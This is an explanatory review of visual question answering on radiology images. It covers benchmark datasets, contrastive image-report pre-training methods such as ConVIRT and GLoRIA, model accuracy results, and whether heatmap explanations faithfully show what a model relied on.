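# Visual question answering on radiology images: interpretable models and what their explanations show

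## Answering questions about radiology images

In radiology visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a medical scan, such as an X-ray or one slice of a CT, and answers a question about it written in ordinary language. Most earlier image-reading software looks for a fixed set of diseases, whereas a VQA system has to handle whatever the user asks. In the first survey of the field, *Medical Visual Question Answering* (2021), Lin, Zhang and colleagues pictured such a system as a consultant to the doctor who ordered the scan. They cited workload studies in which a radiologist had three to four seconds for each CT or MRI image and took 27 phone calls a day.

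Along with an answer, many of these models return a heatmap over the image, a box around a region, or a written reason, which developers offer as an explanation. An answer can be right while its explanation is wrong, so the two need separate tests.

Take a frontal chest X-ray of a patient with fluid around the right lung, which radiologists call a pleural effusion. A doctor might ask:

- "Is there a pleural effusion?" The answer is yes, and it depends on one finding in one part of the image.
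- "Where is the fluid?" The model has to name a place: the base of the right lung.
- "What type of scan is this?" The overall look of the picture gives the answer away, and the patient's illness has no bearing on it.
- "Has the effusion grown since last week?" Nobody can tell from this image alone. The model needs last week's X-ray as well.

### Closed and open questions

*A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) defines a closed question as one with a yes-or-no answer or some other limited choice, such as whether a mass is on the left or the right. An open question has no such limit and may have several correct answers. For example, "Where is the fluid?" is open, but it becomes closed if "left or right?" is added.

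The question format has a large effect on a model's score. In *RadImageNet-VQA*, Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on the same CT and MRI images in several formats. InternVL3.5-14B, a general-purpose model with open weights, named the disease correctly in 11.7% of open questions and 47.1% of multiple-choice ones, where guessing gives 25%. On yes-or-no questions about a disease, it was right 86.7% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 33.7% when the answer was "no". The average of about 60% hides this strong lean towards "yes".

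Open-ended answers also need a grader. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, describe a model that answered "Cervical spondylosis" (wear in the neck) where the reference answer was a paragraph on narrowed discs and worn joints. A clinician would accept the short answer, but standard word-overlap measures scored it zero. Researchers now often use a second language model to judge answers instead. This method handles synonyms better but makes its own mistakes.

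### From pixels to an answer

A neural network computes with numbers, so a part called an encoder first turns the scan and the question into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Most current image encoders cut the picture into small squares, called patches, and produce one vector for each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 16-pixel squares gives 196 patches. For text, the encoder produces one vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

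Attention lets these vectors influence one another. For each vector $i$, the model computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every vector $j$, with the weights adding up to one. It then updates vector $i$ with the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of vector $j$. If the token "effusion" puts large weights on the patches at the base of the lung, information from those patches enters the token's vector. Researchers can draw the weights as a heatmap over the patches, but a model has many attention layers, each with its own weights, so there is no single heatmap for the whole model.

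Lin and colleagues found that most systems of their time had four parts: an image encoder, a language encoder, a fusion module that combines image and text, and an answering module. Today's vision-language models (VLMs) are simpler. Butsanets and colleagues describe them as an image encoder joined by a small adapter to a large language model, which processes the image vectors alongside the tokens of the question. Dual-stream models keep separate encoders for image and text and compare or combine their outputs later. They are usually trained contrastively, which brings the vectors of matching scans and reports closer together.

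The model can then answer by generating text one token at a time, computing a probability for every token it knows at each step, or by choosing from a list. In the Mayo Clinic study *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) show how to make a text-generating model choose from a list. They asked which MRI sequence (the scanner setting that decides which tissues look bright) had produced an image, listed four sequences under the letters A to D, and read off the probability the model gave each letter. In their illustrative example, the T2 sequence gets 0.81 and the FLAIR sequence 0.18, so the model answers T2 with 81% confidence.

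They also tested Clef, a version of the general model Qwen3.8-27B that its developers had fine-tuned to score all listed options at once. On 400 brain MRI volumes, Clef identified the sequence correctly 88.8% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, because Qwen3.8-27B never chose FLAIR. Yet the two models' probabilities separated the four sequences about equally well. Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities therefore already contained most of the information it needed, and the errors arose when it had to pick a letter. This makes a wrong answer weak evidence that a model has missed something in the image.

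### VQA-RAD and SLAKE

Two small datasets dominated the early work, and researchers still report scores on both.

Lau and colleagues built VQA-RAD from MedPix, an open archive of teaching cases. They took 315 images, each from a different patient: 104 CT or MRI slices of the head, 107 chest X-rays and 104 CT slices of the abdomen. Fifteen clinical trainees then wrote questions as they would ask a colleague, along with the answers. This produced 3,515 question-answer pairs and took about 60 hours of specialist time. Of the questions, 1,515 are original, and the rest are paraphrases or versions that fit a template. Lau and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 types, including modality (the type of scan), plane, position, size and presence. Presence questions make up 36% of the original ones and counting questions 1%. Answers are typically a single word, and "yes" and "no" are almost equally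 common.

Liu and colleagues published SLAKE in 2021. It has 642 images and 14,028 question-answer pairs in English and Chinese, covering 12 diseases and 39 organs, according to the review *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024). Doctors selected or reworded questions from a prepared list, whereas VQA-RAD's trainees wrote theirs from scratch. SLAKE also has outlines and boxes around organs and lesions, which later made it useful for checking explanations. It also includes medical facts stored as triplets, such as (heart, function, promote blood flow). These support questions whose answers are not in the image, such as what the organ on the right does.

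A few thousand questions were too few to train an image encoder from scratch, so early designers used encoders already trained on everyday photographs and trained the rest of the model on the medical questions. Because there were so few distinct answers (486 in the original VQA-RAD questions), the models could simply choose from those in the training set. The best of Lau and colleagues' own 2018 models scored 25.4% on open questions and 60.6% on closed ones, where always answering "no" would score 48.9%. Among the open questions, it did well on modality (78.6%) and plane (72.7%), which depend on the general look of the image, but got none right on abnormalities. A model with no medical training gave answers such as "banana" and "clock".

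Scores on the two datasets have risen a great deal since, but they are somewhat suspect. *EVADE* (2026) attributes the strong results largely to fine-tuning on these same datasets. VQA-RAD's test questions are also a random sample, and each image has about ten questions, so many test images also appear in the training set. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) splits the data differently to avoid this leakage. Models can also answer a fair share of the questions in both sets without the image.

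Newer datasets are far bigger. RadImageNet-VQA has 750,000 CT and MRI images and 6.75 million question-answer pairs. Butsanets and colleagues generated the pairs by filling in templates using expert labels. The drawback is that none of the questions came from someone who wanted to know the answer.

### What makes radiology harder than everyday photographs

Everyday VQA questions are often about things that fill much of the image, such as a bus or the colour of a shirt. Radiological findings can be tiny, and models usually receive a downsized scan. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) capped the long side at 768 pixels, though their models could request an enlarged view of a region. A chest X-ray covers roughly 40 centimetres, so at 768 pixels a 5-millimetre nodule is about ten pixels wide and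 can fit inside a single image patch.

Questions about left and right are difficult because the patient's right side conventionally appears on the left of the image. Mirroring images, a standard way to enlarge a set of training photographs, makes the left and right labels wrong in radiology. Performance on these questions has improved quickly, at least on plain X-rays. Mall and colleagues, who work for the company Harrison.ai, report that their previous model scored 68.7% and its successor 85.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 88.2%, and guessing would score 33.3%.

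Most findings a doctor might look for on a given scan are absent, but models tend to report them anyway. When Erickson and Salehi asked about 18 findings on chest CTs, Qwen3.8-27B answered "yes" to 88% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only 17%. The more often Butsanets and colleagues offered "no pathology seen" as an option, the worse the medically trained models did. The team suspects that such models default to reporting disease without checking for its absence. Absent findings are also harder to explain, since a heatmap may have no particular spot to mark for a correct "no".

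A radiologist rarely works from one picture. Lau and colleagues chose one image per question for simplicity, and they acknowledged that useful tools would have to handle stacks of images. The workarounds are still crude. Erickson and Salehi sent each CT slice to the model separately, about 48 per patient, and used the highest "yes" probability from any slice as the answer for the whole scan. This method works much better for "Is there a nodule?" than for a question about a structure that runs through many slices. Harrison.ai's model accepts earlier scans and the patient's history, which a model needs to answer the question about last week's effusion.

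Specialist wording is another obstacle. Lau and colleagues' model answered "yes" to "Is the heart enlarged?" but "no" to the equivalent question "Is cardiomegaly present?" It responded differently to the two wordings in 48 of 151 such pairs. The test is still useful, although the model is now outdated.

The last difficulty is that the reference answers may not match what the image shows. Expert labeling is expensive, so large datasets often take their labels from the reports that radiologists wrote for other doctors. For the chest CTs in Erickson and Salehi's study, a text classifier extracted the labels from the reports. A radiologist may leave an old, harmless finding out of a report, or mention something known only from an earlier scan. The problem is explicit in RadVisDial, a set of question-and-answer dialogues about chest X-rays, where "not mentioned in the report" is one of the four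 permitted answers. A model scored against such labels can be marked wrong for reporting something that is plainly visible.

### How well current models answer

On yes-or-no questions, the best commercial models now find most lesions, and they differ mainly in how often they report lesions that are not there. In November 2026, Gurram and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 3 and 4 families. The models were correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of images with a lesion and reported a finding on 9.0% to 30.9% of the 288 images without one. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest score on lesions but also the most false reports. Gemini 4 Argon had the fewest false reports and scored little more than a percentage point lower on lesions. Some of the false reports may be correct, because at least seven of the nine models reported a finding on 26 of the lesion-free images. The figures are not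 purely radiological, since 83 of the 219 lesions were polyps in colonoscopy images.

Open-weight models still identify findings much less accurately from images than from written reports. Erickson and Salehi measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the finding than to one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 18 chest CT findings, Clef and Qwen3.8-27B both scored about 0.99 when given the written reports, but only 0.749 and 0.668, respectively, when given the CT images. The models evidently know the terms but have trouble spotting the findings in the scan.

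Models differ more when they describe images in their own words than when they choose from a list. In Harrison.ai's own tests from July 2026, GPT-5.4 picked the right diagnosis from a list in 77.6% of cases, compared with 82.0% for the company's model. The company also built a simulation of the British radiology fellowship examination, which requires models to describe abnormal X-rays in their own words. The larger Harrison.ai system passed 62.5% of the 16 papers, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none. The evaluation is the vendor's own, a language model marked the examination, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4. Even so, it is hard to attribute the size of the drop between the two formats to the marking alone.

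Models can also be overconfident on hard cases. RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test from Ashoka University in India, gives models and radiologists 200 difficult cases, rewards confident correct answers, and deducts points for confident wrong ones. Radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, the top model nearly matched the radiologists. A year earlier, on the first version of the test, radiologists had reached 83% and the best model about 30%. The Decoder names no models from the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families, so the gap may already be smaller.

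### Four questions to ask of an explanation

Accuracy figures don't show what a model's answers are based on. The nine models in Gurram and colleagues' study still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of lesions after the researchers erased them from the images, although specialists could still see a finding in some of the edited images. An explanation should help users notice such cases. Whether it does depends on several properties, which researchers measure in different ways.

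| Property | What it asks | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation agreement | Does the explanation mark the place a radiologist would mark? | Measure its overlap with a radiologist's box or outline |
| Image reliance | Does the answer change when the image changes and the question stays the same? | Remove, swap or edit the image |
| Faithfulness | Does the explanation identify what caused the answer? | Hide or alter the marked region and see whether the answer changes |
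| Usefulness | Does the explanation improve a clinician's decisions, above all when the model is wrong? | Have clinicians read scans with and without it |

A heatmap can highlight the right finding without showing what the model relied on. In an invented case, a patient has a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors have already put in a drain to let it out. Asked whether there is a pneumothorax, the model says "yes", and its heatmap highlights the pocket of air at the top of the lung. A radiologist would draw the box in the same place, so localisation agreement is excellent. But the answer stays "yes" when the pocket of air is covered and changes to "no" when the drain is covered, because the model has learned that patients with drains tend to have a pneumothorax. The answer relied on a part of the image that the heatmap left dark, so the heatmap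 is unfaithful.

The mistake does not harm this patient. The next patient also has a drain, but the lung has fully re-expanded. The model again answers "yes", and the heatmap again highlights the top of the lung. The heatmap is plausible, meaning that it looks convincing whether or not it is faithful, and it could lead a tired doctor to see air that is no longer there.

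## Matching images with reports: pre-training with two encoders

### Why models train on reports first

The early question-answering datasets are too small to train an image encoder, but hospitals have far more text about images in their radiologists' reports. Developers therefore train models in two steps. During pre-training, a model learns from images paired with reports, or with captions from journal articles, without manual labels. During fine-tuning, it learns a particular task, such as answering questions, from a small labelled set.

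A lot of later work builds on ConVIRT, a method that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*. They trained it on about 217,000 image-text pairs from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and their reports. At the time, most developers started from an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, or used hand-written rules to extract disease labels from reports. These rules were error-prone and covered only a few diseases.

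Learning from the images alone did not work well either, because chest X-rays look so much alike. Zhang and colleagues used one X-ray to search for others with the same abnormality. With eight categories of abnormality, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Among the top ten results, 42.9% were correct with ConVIRT, 20.6% with the better of two image-only methods, and 14.4% with the ImageNet encoder.

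ConVIRT also reduced the need for labels. Zhang and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output to detect pneumonia. ConVIRT reached an AUROC of 0.907 with 1% of the labels (about 250 X-rays), while the ImageNet encoder reached 0.869 with all the labels. Zhang and colleagues did not test question answering.

### One stream or two

ConVIRT is a dual-stream model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-and-Language Pretraining*, distinguish this design from the single-stream one by the point at which image and text meet. A single-stream model joins the text tokens $X^T$ and image tokens $X^V$ into one sequence and passes it through one encoder:

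$$H = \text{Encoder}([X^T, X^V])$$

In a single-stream model, every word can influence every image patch from the first layer on. A dual-stream model encodes the text and the image separately, as $H^T = \text{Encoder}_T(X^T)$ and $H^V = \text{Encoder}_V(X^V)$, then relates the two either through a further module that mixes them or only through a training loss that compares them.

Single-stream and dual-stream designs suit different training tasks. MMBERT, a single-stream radiology model, learns by filling in hidden words of a caption with the image as context. A dual-stream model usually learns by matching images with text. Because it produces separate vectors for each, a hospital could encode its image archive once and then compare any new sentence with every image in it.

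Keeping the image and text encoders separate is a handicap for VQA. In *Medical Vision Language Pretraining* (2023), a survey of 74 papers, Shrestha, Amgain and colleagues describe encoders that never mix their outputs as simple and easy to reuse, but limited on tasks that need image and text together. The image encoder processes the image without access to the question, so its output must already contain whatever a user might ask about. To answer questions, a dual-stream model needs an added component that combines the two streams.

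### The contrastive loss

ConVIRT trains on a batch of $N$ image-report pairs at a time, with $N = 32$ in the main experiments. For each pair, the program crops and distorts the image slightly at random and picks one random sentence from the report. An encoder and a small projection network turn the image into a vector $v_i$ of 512 numbers, and a second encoder and projection turn the sentence into a vector $u_i$ of the same length. The image-to-text loss for pair $i$ is

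$$\ell_i^{(v \to u)} = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle v_i, u_i \rangle / \tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\langle v_i, u_k \rangle / \tau)}$$

Here $\langle v_i, u_k \rangle$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $k$. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The numerator is the score of the image's own text, and the denominator is the sum of the scores of all the texts in the batch. The fraction is therefore the probability the model assigns to the correct text, and the negative logarithm turns a high probability into a small loss.

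The text-to-image loss, $\ell_i^{(u \to v)}$, reverses the task: it takes one text and asks which of the $N$ images belongs to it. ConVIRT's total loss averages each of the two over the batch, written here with a bar, and adds the averages with fixed weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.75\, \bar{\ell}^{(v \to u)} + 0.25\, \bar{\ell}^{(u \to v)}$$

Zhang and colleagues gave finding the text for an image three times as much weight as finding the image for a text.

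In an example batch of three image-report pairs, one image has a similarity of 0.8 to its own report, A, 0.6 to report B and 0.1 to report C. Reports B and C are from other patients. The temperature is 0.1, as in ConVIRT.

| Report | Similarity | Similarity ÷ 0.1 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the image's own) | 0.8 | 8 | 2,981.0 | 0.880 |
| B | 0.6 | 6 | 403.4 | 0.119 |
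| C | 0.1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.001 |

The loss is $-\ln 0.880$, or about 0.13. At a temperature of 1, report A would get a probability of only 0.43 from the same similarities. At 0.01 it would get practically 1, which leaves almost no loss to learn from. When Zhang and colleagues used a written description to search for images with ConVIRT, the share of correct images in the top ten fell from 57.5% to 31.0% at a temperature of 1 and to 21.0% at 0.01.

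The comparison within a batch also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained a variant that joined the two encoders' outputs and predicted "match" or "mismatch". It did fairly well at finding similar images, with 38.8% of its top five results correct against ConVIRT's 45.0%. When searching from written descriptions, it got 15.5%, barely above guessing, while ConVIRT got 60.0%, because only ConVIRT's training had made image and text vectors directly comparable.

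### When another patient's report also fits

Suppose the image shows a right pleural effusion and report B, from a different patient, describes one too. A doctor would accept B as a description of the image. The loss still penalizes matching the image with B, because only report A comes from the same patient.

If training lowers B's similarity from 0.6 to 0.3, A's probability rises to 0.992 and the loss drops from 0.13 to 0.008. The gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong report's similarity equals that report's probability divided by the temperature. Before B's similarity falls, this is about 1.2 for B and 0.008 for C, so training acts most strongly on the wrong report that fits the image best. If B had exactly the same wording as A, the text encoder would give both the same vector. Their probabilities would then be equal, and the loss could never fall below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

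Such reports, called false negatives, are common in radiology. In *That's the Wrong Lung!* (2022), McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues report that 21.8% of the training images in Chest ImaGenome, an annotated version of MIMIC-CXR, have reports with no sentence marked abnormal. At that rate, a normal X-ray in a random batch of 32 would be compared with about seven normal reports from other patients. ConVIRT's use of single sentences adds to the problem, since "The heart is normal in size" fits many patients, ill or healthy.

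*MedCLIP* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the all-or-nothing target with a graded one. *Enhancing medical vision-language contrastive learning via inter-matching relation modelling* (2024) uses the same idea and describes how to compute the target. A labelling program called CheXpert marks which findings on a fixed list are present in each report. The target for an image and a report is the cosine similarity between that report's list and the list from the image's own report.

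In the example, suppose the only finding is an effusion in A and B and a pneumothorax in C. The label similarities are then 1, 1 and 0, and scaling them to add up to one gives targets of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The loss becomes $-0.5 \ln 0.880 - 0.5 \ln 0.119$, or about 1.13. The loss now falls when B moves closer to the image, and it is lowest when A and B are equally similar to the image.

As a result, MedCLIP beat the best earlier method with 20,000 training examples, where that method had used about 200,000. Wang and colleagues also stopped requiring the image and text to come from the same patient, so they could pair any image with any report whose labels were known. This multiplied the usable pairs, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from fixing false negatives.

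Graded targets can ignore details that some questions depend on. The CheXpert label records that an effusion is present but not its side or size, so reports of a left and a right effusion count as equally good matches for the same image. A model needs the side to answer "Where is the fluid?" False negatives are also still an open problem for some kinds of scan. *Multimodal Semantic-Aware Contrastive Learning For False Negative Mitigation in 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) found no earlier work that addressed them in image-text training on 3D scans.

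### From whole images to regions

ConVIRT's loss compares one vector for the whole image with one for the text, an approach researchers call global alignment. The image vector has to represent everything in the picture, so it may hold little information about a small effusion. Local alignment compares words or sentences with regions of the image.

The best-known example is GLoRIA, by Huang, Shen and colleagues (2021). It keeps ConVIRT's global loss and adds a local one. The image encoder supplies a vector $v_j$ for each of $M$ regions, which form a 19-by-19 grid, and the text encoder supplies a vector $t_i$ for each word. The tokeniser may split "cardiomegaly" into four pieces, so GLoRIA averages the pieces to get one vector for the whole term. It then takes three steps:

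1. It computes the similarity of word $i$ to every region, $s_{ij} = t_i^\top v_j$.
2. It turns the similarities into weights that add up to one across the image, $a_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij}/\tau_2) / \sum_{k=1}^{M} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau_2)$.
3. It forms a weighted average of the regions, $c_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, which serves as the image's version of that word.

The local loss compares each $c_i$ with its word $t_i$, combines the results over the whole report, and requires the true report to score higher than the others in the batch. The model learns the regions only from paired images and reports, without location labels.

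Arranging the weights $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{iM}$ on the grid and enlarging it to the size of the X-ray produces a heatmap for word $i$. Averaging the heatmaps of several words gives one for a phrase. Because the weights for each word must add up to one, every word gets a heatmap, including "stable" and "the".

The local loss helped most on tasks that depend on small areas. Huang and colleagues trained models to outline a pneumothorax and measured the overlap with expert outlines by the Dice score, where 1 is perfect. With 1% of the training outlines, models that started from GLoRIA scored 0.358 and those that started from ConVIRT scored 0.250. With all the outlines, GLoRIA scored 0.634, about the same as the ImageNet encoder (0.635), which was pre-trained without reports. When the team used images to search for reports, 69.2% of GLoRIA's top five results were correct, compared with 67.0% for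 ConVIRT.

GLoRIA's larger gain over ConVIRT, on pneumonia classification, is less certain. Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.861 for GLoRIA and 0.774 for ConVIRT with 1% of the labels. But they had to rebuild ConVIRT from its description, and Zhang and colleagues had obtained 0.907 with their own version on a different split of the same data.

Single words may also be the wrong unit to match with image regions, since "small" or "left" means little without the rest of the sentence. *Location-Aware Pretraining for Medical Difference Visual Question Answering* (2026) argues that links between words and regions are unreliable without supervision, so its method trains on the phrases and bounding boxes in Chest ImaGenome. Other researchers align whole sentences with regions, which gives each piece of text more context and still requires no boxes.

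### What makes report text hard to match

Much of a report does not describe the image. A typical report has a findings section, which records what is visible ("opacity at the right base"), and an impression section, which draws the conclusion ("pneumonia"). ConVIRT picks its random sentence from either section. Shrestha and colleagues describe a later method, IMITATE, which matches the findings with image features from several levels of the encoder and the impression only with high-level features.

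Negation is harder because "no pleural effusion" and "pleural effusion" share most of their words but mean the opposite. A text encoder that uses context can in principle tell them apart, but a local loss still has to match the word "effusion" to some region of an image that shows none. Graded targets also depend on negation, since the labelling program must recognise when a report says a finding is absent. Shrestha and colleagues note that such programs exist mainly for chest X-ray reports and do not transfer well to CT or MRI.

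Some report sentences refer to images that the model never receives. "Decreased consolidation" compares the current X-ray with an earlier one, and a model that receives only the current one may learn to associate "decreased" with any consolidation at all. The BioViL-T method adds the earlier image when there is one. Other sentences don't refer to anything in a specific place, and the radiologist who worked with McInerney and colleagues noticed that these made up a large share of report sentences.

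ConVIRT's training mirrors half of the images but leaves the sentences unchanged, which introduces left-right errors. The encoder could still work out the side from the position of the heart, which is mirrored too, but this cue is much harder to learn.

### From alignment to answers

Eslami, Meinel and de Melo (2023) ran an early test of whether aligning images with text helps a model answer questions. In *PubMedCLIP*, they took CLIP, OpenAI's general image-text model, whose training loss is a simplified version of ConVIRT's, and trained it further on ROCO, a set of about 80,000 medical images with captions from journal articles. They then put its image encoder into two existing VQA systems in place of an encoder trained only on images. According to the preprint, *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain* (2021), overall accuracy rose by up to 3%.

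More data helped further. *BiomedCLIP* (2023) applies the same approach to 15 million image-text pairs from scientific articles. In a comparison that Zou and Yin (2025) compiled for *Alignment, Mining and Fusion*, BiomedCLIP scored 75.2% on VQA-RAD and 85.4% on SLAKE, compared with 72.1% and 80.1% for PubMedCLIP. The single-stream MMBERT scored 72.0% on VQA-RAD, almost the same as PubMedCLIP, so two encoders gave no clear advantage in accuracy at that stage.

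Questions can also be part of pre-training. In *Design as Desired*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) turned 5,360 Chinese reports on breast and thyroid ultrasound into 23,572 question-answer pairs. Some questions asked for the whole report, some for a description of one anatomical region, and some whether there was a nodule and where. The questions were meant to direct the model to details that a global loss can overlook.

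The evaluation covered report writing and image recognition but not VQA accuracy. In a sample of 100 generated breast reports, adding the questions raised the precision of nodule mentions from 85.0% to 87.5% and the share of nodules found from 94% to 100%. The overlap between the wording of the generated reports and that of the radiologists' reports hardly changed.

Su and colleagues added a module that converts image features into vectors resembling text. By itself, the module lowered the word-overlap score from 0.743 to 0.722. When they added a second loss to align the original image features with the reports, the score rose to 0.767. They argue that pulling image features straight towards text discards fine visual detail, and that the second loss helps to keep it.

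Zou and Yin's own model, AMiF, combines most of these ideas, and they measured the effect of each as they added it. They first aligned images with reports, then added alignment between different views of the same patient and between reports. For local alignment, they assigned image patches to words so that the matched pairs were as similar as possible overall. They took graded targets from BiomedCLIP. Last, they added hard-negative mining, which trains the model on the mismatched pairs it is most likely to mistake for matches.

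| Pre-training | VQA-RAD accuracy | SLAKE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Global image-report alignment only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| + image-image and report-report alignment | 77.9% | 82.6% |
| + local alignment | 78.4% | 83.8% |
| + graded targets | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| + hard-negative mining | 80.5% | 86.7% |

Graded targets brought the largest gain on both datasets. The final step on VQA-RAD amounts to about three more correct answers on the standard test set of 451 questions.

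Hard-negative mining also partly works against the graded targets. For each image, AMiF draws a report from another patient, favoring those that BiomedCLIP rates as similar, and trains a classifier to label the pair a mismatch. In the earlier example, it would often draw report B. The model learns a useful distinction if B describes a left effusion and the image shows a right one, but if B describes the same thing as A, the model has to find some irrelevant difference between them.

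AMiF's other addition, which Zou and Yin call selective knowledge fusion, comes at the answering stage. The model receives the list of answers that occur in the dataset, and a gate with values between 0 and 1 controls how much of it to mix into the combined representation of image and question. Without this fusion, AMiF scored 79.0% on VQA-RAD and 84.3% on SLAKE, so fusion added 1.5 and 2.4 points. Since the "knowledge" is a list of possible answers, part of the gain may come from learning which answers a dataset favours.

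The same network scored 75.6% on VQA-RAD without the pre-training or the answer list, which is still higher than PubMedCLIP. Differences between published systems therefore reflect newer networks and better answering modules as well as alignment. Zou and Yin's step-by-step results are better evidence of the effect of pre-training, and in them the complete pre-training added about three points.

In today's VLMs, an adapter passes the output of the image encoder, often one aligned in this way, to a large language model. An early example, PeFoMed, scored 77.4% on VQA-RAD and 82.1% on SLAKE in Zou and Yin's comparison, below AMiF on both. The newer design's advantage is more its range, because the language model can handle questions and answers that no training set contained. The language model still depends on the image encoder for all visual information, so it cannot restore the difference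 between a small effusion and a large one if pre-training removed it.

### Does alignment make a model interpretable?

Shrestha and colleagues list better interpretability among the benefits of local alignment, because the weights let people see connections between words and regions. Huang and colleagues were more careful, writing that attention is not explanation and presenting four examples of GLoRIA's maps as illustrations. For a map to explain an answer, training must have linked the phrase to the right region, the map must respond to the phrase, and the answering stage must have used that link.

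The training loss rewards the use of any image feature that helps pick out the correct report, so the encoders may come to associate "pneumothorax" with a chest drain rather than with the pneumothorax itself, as in the invented case above.

McInerney and colleagues tested how well GLoRIA links images with text, using the version that Huang and colleagues released. For each X-ray, the model had to choose between a sentence from its report and one from another patient's. Using the global vectors, it chose correctly 70.3% of the time. Using the local vectors, from which the maps are made, it chose correctly 55.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 43.3% of the time on X-rays with an abnormality. Part of the weakness came from testing GLoRIA on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Retraining on Chest ImaGenome raised the local vectors' accuracy to 70.2% overall and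 63.8% on abnormal images.

The maps looked reasonable by one measure, since a pixel inside the annotated box had a 69% chance of scoring higher than a pixel outside it. However, the boxes often enclosed a whole lung when the finding was much smaller. The only radiologist who rated the maps was less impressed, giving them 3.1 out of 5 for covering the relevant area, 1.8 for leaving out the rest and 1.7 for being intuitive.

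McInerney and colleagues then swapped "left" and "right" in the text, so that "small right pleural effusion" became "small left pleural effusion". A map that follows the text should move to the other lung and overlap much less with the original box. The overlap hardly changed, even when they substituted a random sentence from another report. It fell clearly only when they used boxes from other images. GLoRIA's maps thus seem to mark areas that stand out in the image, largely regardless of the phrase.

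Two changes made the maps more responsive to the text. The first added a "no attention" option, which lets the model attend to no region when a sentence has no location. The radiologist rated this version the most precise and the most intuitive. The second was brief training on 30 examples with boxes, which raised the pixel measure from 56% to 64% for the retrained model. Both versions were slightly worse at picking the correct sentence. A third version, trained with random words hidden, was the best at picking sentences from local vectors, but its maps responded less to changes in the text. A model can therefore match images with reports well without locating what the reports describe.

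Even a map that passed all these tests would show only what the two encoders associate with a phrase. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* describes how PubMedCLIP's VQA system keeps the aligned image encoder, adds features from another image network, and processes the question with a separate, older type of text network. A similarity map for "effusion" made with PubMedCLIP's text encoder could look neat even though that encoder played no part in the answer.

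The same gap exists when a language model writes the answer. The model receives the image vectors through the adapter and combines them with the question in its own layers, so it can give a region far more or less weight than the similarity map does. It can also ignore the image and answer from the wording of the question. AMiF can also draw on the list that passes through the gate. UnICLAM, which shares parameters between its encoders and learns masks over the input, is intended to be interpretable by design. For any of these models, finding out which regions an answer depended on requires changing the image and observing the answer.

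## Heatmaps and how well they match radiologists' markings

A heatmap scores each part of a scan by its importance to one answer. Developers compute these scores from the model's attention weights, from gradients, or by hiding parts of the image and rerunning the model. These methods measure different things, so they can produce different maps for the same answer.

All of these methods need a target, the number that the map should explain. For a model that picks from a list, the target is usually the score of the chosen answer. For a model that writes text, it can be the score of a single word, and the words "effusion" and "left" in "small effusion on the left" may get quite different maps. In the examples below, a doctor asks whether a chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion, the model answers "yes", and its image encoder works on a grid of 14 by 14 patches.

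### Attention and attention rollout

To produce each token, a language model computes attention weights over everything that came before it, including the image patches. The simplest heatmap displays those weights:

1. Find the position from which the model produced the token "yes".
2. In a chosen layer, read off that position's weights for the 196 patches. A layer has several attention heads, which compute weights in parallel, so average over them.
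3. Turn the 196 numbers into a map in the same way as GLoRIA's weights, and give the highest number the brightest colour.

The map measures how much of each patch's vector went into the mix at that position, but not what later layers did with the mix. The model also computes the weights before it chooses a word, so the map would be identical if the answer had been "no". Because the highest weight always gets the brightest colour, a map can look decisive even when the patches received 3% of the attention and the words of the question received the rest.

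Some tokens, called "attention sinks", receive large attention weights regardless of their content. Mall and colleagues correct their model's confidence scores for these sinks. An image patch that acts as a sink would appear on a heatmap as a bright spot unrelated to the patient.

There is a further problem in the later layers. By then a patch's vector no longer describes that patch alone, because earlier layers have mixed in information from other patches. Attention rollout tries to trace this mixing back to the start. For each layer $l$, it averages the heads into one matrix $A_l$, in which each row holds the weights of one position. It then adds the identity matrix $I$, because every position also carries its own vector forward, and multiplies the layers together:

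$$\tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I), \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2 \tilde{A}_1$$

The row of $R$ that belongs to the answer's position gives the estimated share of each patch.

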